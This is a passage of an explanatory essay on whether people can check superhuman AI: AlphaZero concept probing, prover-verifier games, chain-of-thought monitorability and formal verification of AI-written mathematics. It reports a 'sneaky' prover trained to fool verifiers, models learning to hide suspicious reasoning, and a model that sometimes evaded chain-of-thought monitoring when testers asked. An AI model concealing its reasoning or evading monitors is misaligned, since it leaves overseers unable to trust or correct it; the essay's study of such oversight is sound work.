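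A network's ontology is the set of things in its picture of the world, and it may not match ours. The predictor might track atoms, or something stranger, and have no single representation of "the diamond". Someone would then have to decide which of its states count as the diamond being there, which is easy if a thief carries the stone away but much harder if a machine replaces its atoms one at a time. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and found a possible failure in each one they considered. Their work doesn't establish how likely the worst case is.

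Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expected the thoughts of a highly capable system to be so alien that they would translate poorly into human ones, even if people could decode the numbers that represent them. He also thought people couldn't check such a system's plans, because they would understand less than the system about how the world would respond. And a system that knows people are checking could choose plans that look good to them. Yudkowsky offered little experimental evidence for these arguments, which are about future systems.

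### When checking is easier than finding

The usual reply is that people can often check an answer they could never have found. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, describe this as the central hypothesis behind many methods for supervising advanced AI. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 might take dozens of divisions by hand, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

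This example is unusually favourable. Checking seems to be reliably easier only under certain conditions:

1. People can state in advance what counts as a right answer.
2. Someone can support the answer with evidence short enough to go through.
3. A mistake is visible in that evidence to a person who knows less than its author.
4. The checker still works when the author searches for wrong answers that look right.

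The first two can fail in chess. A player can check the claim "White can force mate in two moves" by going through Black's replies, but "White is slightly better" is a judgment about more possible games than anyone can go through.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one false solution in 1,000. If a system tries 1,000 false solutions and the checker's mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that the checker accepts at least one. A more capable system can try more false solutions, so a checker that works well against today's system may not work well against that system's successor.

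### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test of whether a network learns human concepts without human data. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person when it combines its neural network with a search through possible moves.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of each concept for each position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote down what makes a position good. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin. For each concept and layer, they then trained a probe to predict the concept's value c from the activations z:

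prediction = w · z + b

A penalty kept most of the weights in w at zero, so that the probe couldn't do much calculation itself. The score on new positions was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average c)²

A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For Stockfish's overall verdict on a position, the score exceeded 0.75 after ten layers of the trained network, so the squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. The researchers could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. So the network apparently looks at least one move ahead before the search begins.

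The probes did badly on several features of pawn structure, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero might not need these features, or the penalty on w might keep the probes from detecting features spread over many squares.

Even the errors made some sense. In a dozen of the worst, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in every case White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play it out, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

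This is good evidence against the view that a superhuman system must think in wholly alien terms. However, McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only a correlation. The network might represent something that correlates with the human concept, or it might not use the information at all. They also searched mostly for concepts that people already had, and a probe for a known concept such as "king safety" can't reveal concepts that are new to people.

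### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Two years later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for the concepts that people lack. Their method has four main steps:

1. Find positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The stronger one has probably learned something that the weaker one hasn't.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that it rejected, and find the sparsest direction v for which

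   v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

   at every move. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the preferred and rejected lines. (For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed.)
3. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and keep the concept only if the student then does better on new positions of the same kind.
4. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games describe v better than patterns from human games do.

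The third step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then took part in a study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

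| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Puzzles solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 and 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 and 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 and 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 and 7 of 16 |

The last column follows from the percentages and the number of puzzles in each round. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then seems to waste a move by retreating to a square the bishop could have reached at once. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. The attack matters because the pushed pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster understood this on seeing AlphaZero's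 calculations. After solving none of the first four puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

A grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involves valuing space above material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round, though not all the ideas behind it, and rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters rely on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero applies much more flexibly.

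The study answers part of Daniel Filan's objection to Olah's curve. Filan had said he knew of nothing new about Go that anyone had learned by looking inside a program. In chess, at least, researchers have now found ideas inside a network that were new to some of the best players, who seem to have learned them.

The evidence is thin, though. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The selection of concepts matters even more, because some of the rejected candidates may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach, though many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position. So the study shows that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but not what share of them.

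It also tested learning rather than checking. The players knew the moves they were studying came from AlphaZero. Nobody gave them a bad move with persuasive analysis to see whether they would reject it, which is the situation Yudkowsky worries about.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied checking when solutions may be written to fool the checker. They used two language models and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right.

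In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions. They then train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" one has to write wrong solutions that convince it. If a solution scores above the average of its batch, the prover's reward is

± (verifier's score − average score)

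The sign is positive if the solution suits the prover's role and negative otherwise. If the average score is 0.5, a correct solution that scores 1.5 gets the helpful prover 1 point but would get the sneaky prover −1. Any solution below the average gets −1. The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so it learns to catch them.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the answer right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and noticeably less accurate with the trained model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

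After several rounds of the game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the one trained only for correctness.

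Encouragingly, training against a small model also made solutions clearer to people, which Kirchner and colleagues had not expected. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to check. The researchers can't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the method to work. If so, the method may fail for people who are much less capable than the system they want to check.

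The game also trains a model to deceive. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and contractors caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws. The researchers knew which role the prover was playing and which answers were right, but people supervising a superhuman system might know neither.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 percent. In their own version of the earlier method, where one model does both jobs, that model got 22.3 percent right. They admit that this figure may be low partly because the model had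 no chance to reason before writing its proof.

So the tax may not be inevitable, but these were small and fairly old models, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer, which was wrong 43 percent of the time. Because only the final answer has to match, a translated solution can be valid and easy to follow but unrelated to how the solver reached its answer.

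### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

A valid proof is enough to show that an answer is right, but people who want to know whether a model is planning something harmful need the reasoning that actually led to its action. Current language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of bad intent.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this can work. A transformer with 60 layers can apply at most 60 layers of processing in sequence before it has to produce a token. It can reuse earlier results from the same layer or below, but it can feed the results of its top layers back to the bottom only by writing them down. A calculation with hundreds of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text, which makes the chain of thought part of the computation.

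This argument doesn't apply to easy tasks. When Claude worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the J-lens found "spider" in its middle layers, although the model never wrote the word. A harmful decision might need no more steps than that. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the words don't have to have their usual meanings. Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which was trained only for correctness, wrote text that contractors struggled to follow but still got the right answers. Training that rewards only results can therefore make written reasoning less like ordinary language. Penalising suspicious thoughts might only teach a model to hide them, as with training against a probe.

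Developers could also build models that don't need to reason in text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists latent reasoning, in which a model passes activations from one step to the next without turning them into words, among the changes that could make monitoring impossible. The paper proposes that developers track legibility and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text, by asking a language model to rate samples of reasoning. These ratings are useful warning signs, but they don't test honesty, because both can be high even if the text isn't what produced the answer.

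On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from the number of layers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed document on the model, which reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

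OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is compatible with the evasion finding, because the evasion came mostly from tests that asked for it. But a model can get fewer flags either by misbehaving less or by concealing its misbehaviour better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought, and that need is one of the main practical reasons to want readable activations.

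Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Running 60 layers four times, for example, would allow 240 layers of processing without any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

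If that happened, there would be a stronger case for interpretability research, but it would also be harder, because researchers would have to find in the activations many of the intermediate steps that models now write down.

### What a computer can check in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families. The results include claimed solutions to famous open problems, such as a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This is an unusually clear case of people having to check reasoning they hadn't managed to produce themselves.

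For some results, the company also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument unambiguously, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the model, read its activations or understand how it found the proof. The condition about persuasive wrong answers also stops being a problem, because style doesn't affect the kernel's check.

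Finding a proof can still take much longer than checking it. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids, in September. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said that finding the solution took 88 hours and that putting it into Lean and verifying it took 17 hours.

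But the kernel checks only the theorem as someone has written it. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. As a result, the statement

(a − b) × (b − a) = 0

is a true theorem about all natural numbers a and b in Lean, because one of the two brackets is always 0. A reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would think it false, since 3 and 5 should give −4. In research mathematics, the definitions can run to hundreds of lines, and a similar mismatch could be very hard to notice. An expert still has to read the definitions and the final statement and confirm that they express the original problem. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but a computer can't do it alone.

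Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Lean will also accept a proof that no mathematician can follow, and some mathematicians doubt that the manuscripts are clear enough for others to build on. A company could therefore know that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why.

The method, like the proposals for provably safe AI, needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody knows how to write "the diamond is still in the vault" as a precise statement about a predictor's activations. Mathematics meets the first condition for easy checking better than almost any other subject, so success there is weak evidence that people could check a superhuman system's advice on medicine or politics.

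### The results without a formal proof

About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof when Techno-Science described the collection. If each family has one main result, people have to check the other 216 or so themselves. OpenAI warns that some of these could contain errors. By contrast, all ten mathematical results that the company announced in August had complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026).

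Checking these results probably takes longer than finding them. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while experts often need months to review a major proof, and only a few people may know the field well enough to do it. In February, when OpenAI tried a set of ten research problems, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

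The reviewers have little other information. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It didn't release the prompts, although an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose them. The group has not endorsed the results.

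Problems appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and hypotheses, or fix citations. A tired reader could miss a sign error that the kernel would catch at once. According to coverage that month, mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims.

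Those 17 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent of the total, reflect only the problems that someone found almost immediately, and some were minor, so the figure shouldn't be treated as an error rate. Readers will also pay most attention to the more famous results, so the errors they find won't represent the whole collection. A random sample would be more informative. If experts thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen unformalized manuscripts and found no serious error, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the unformalized manuscripts contained a serious error that such a check would catch.
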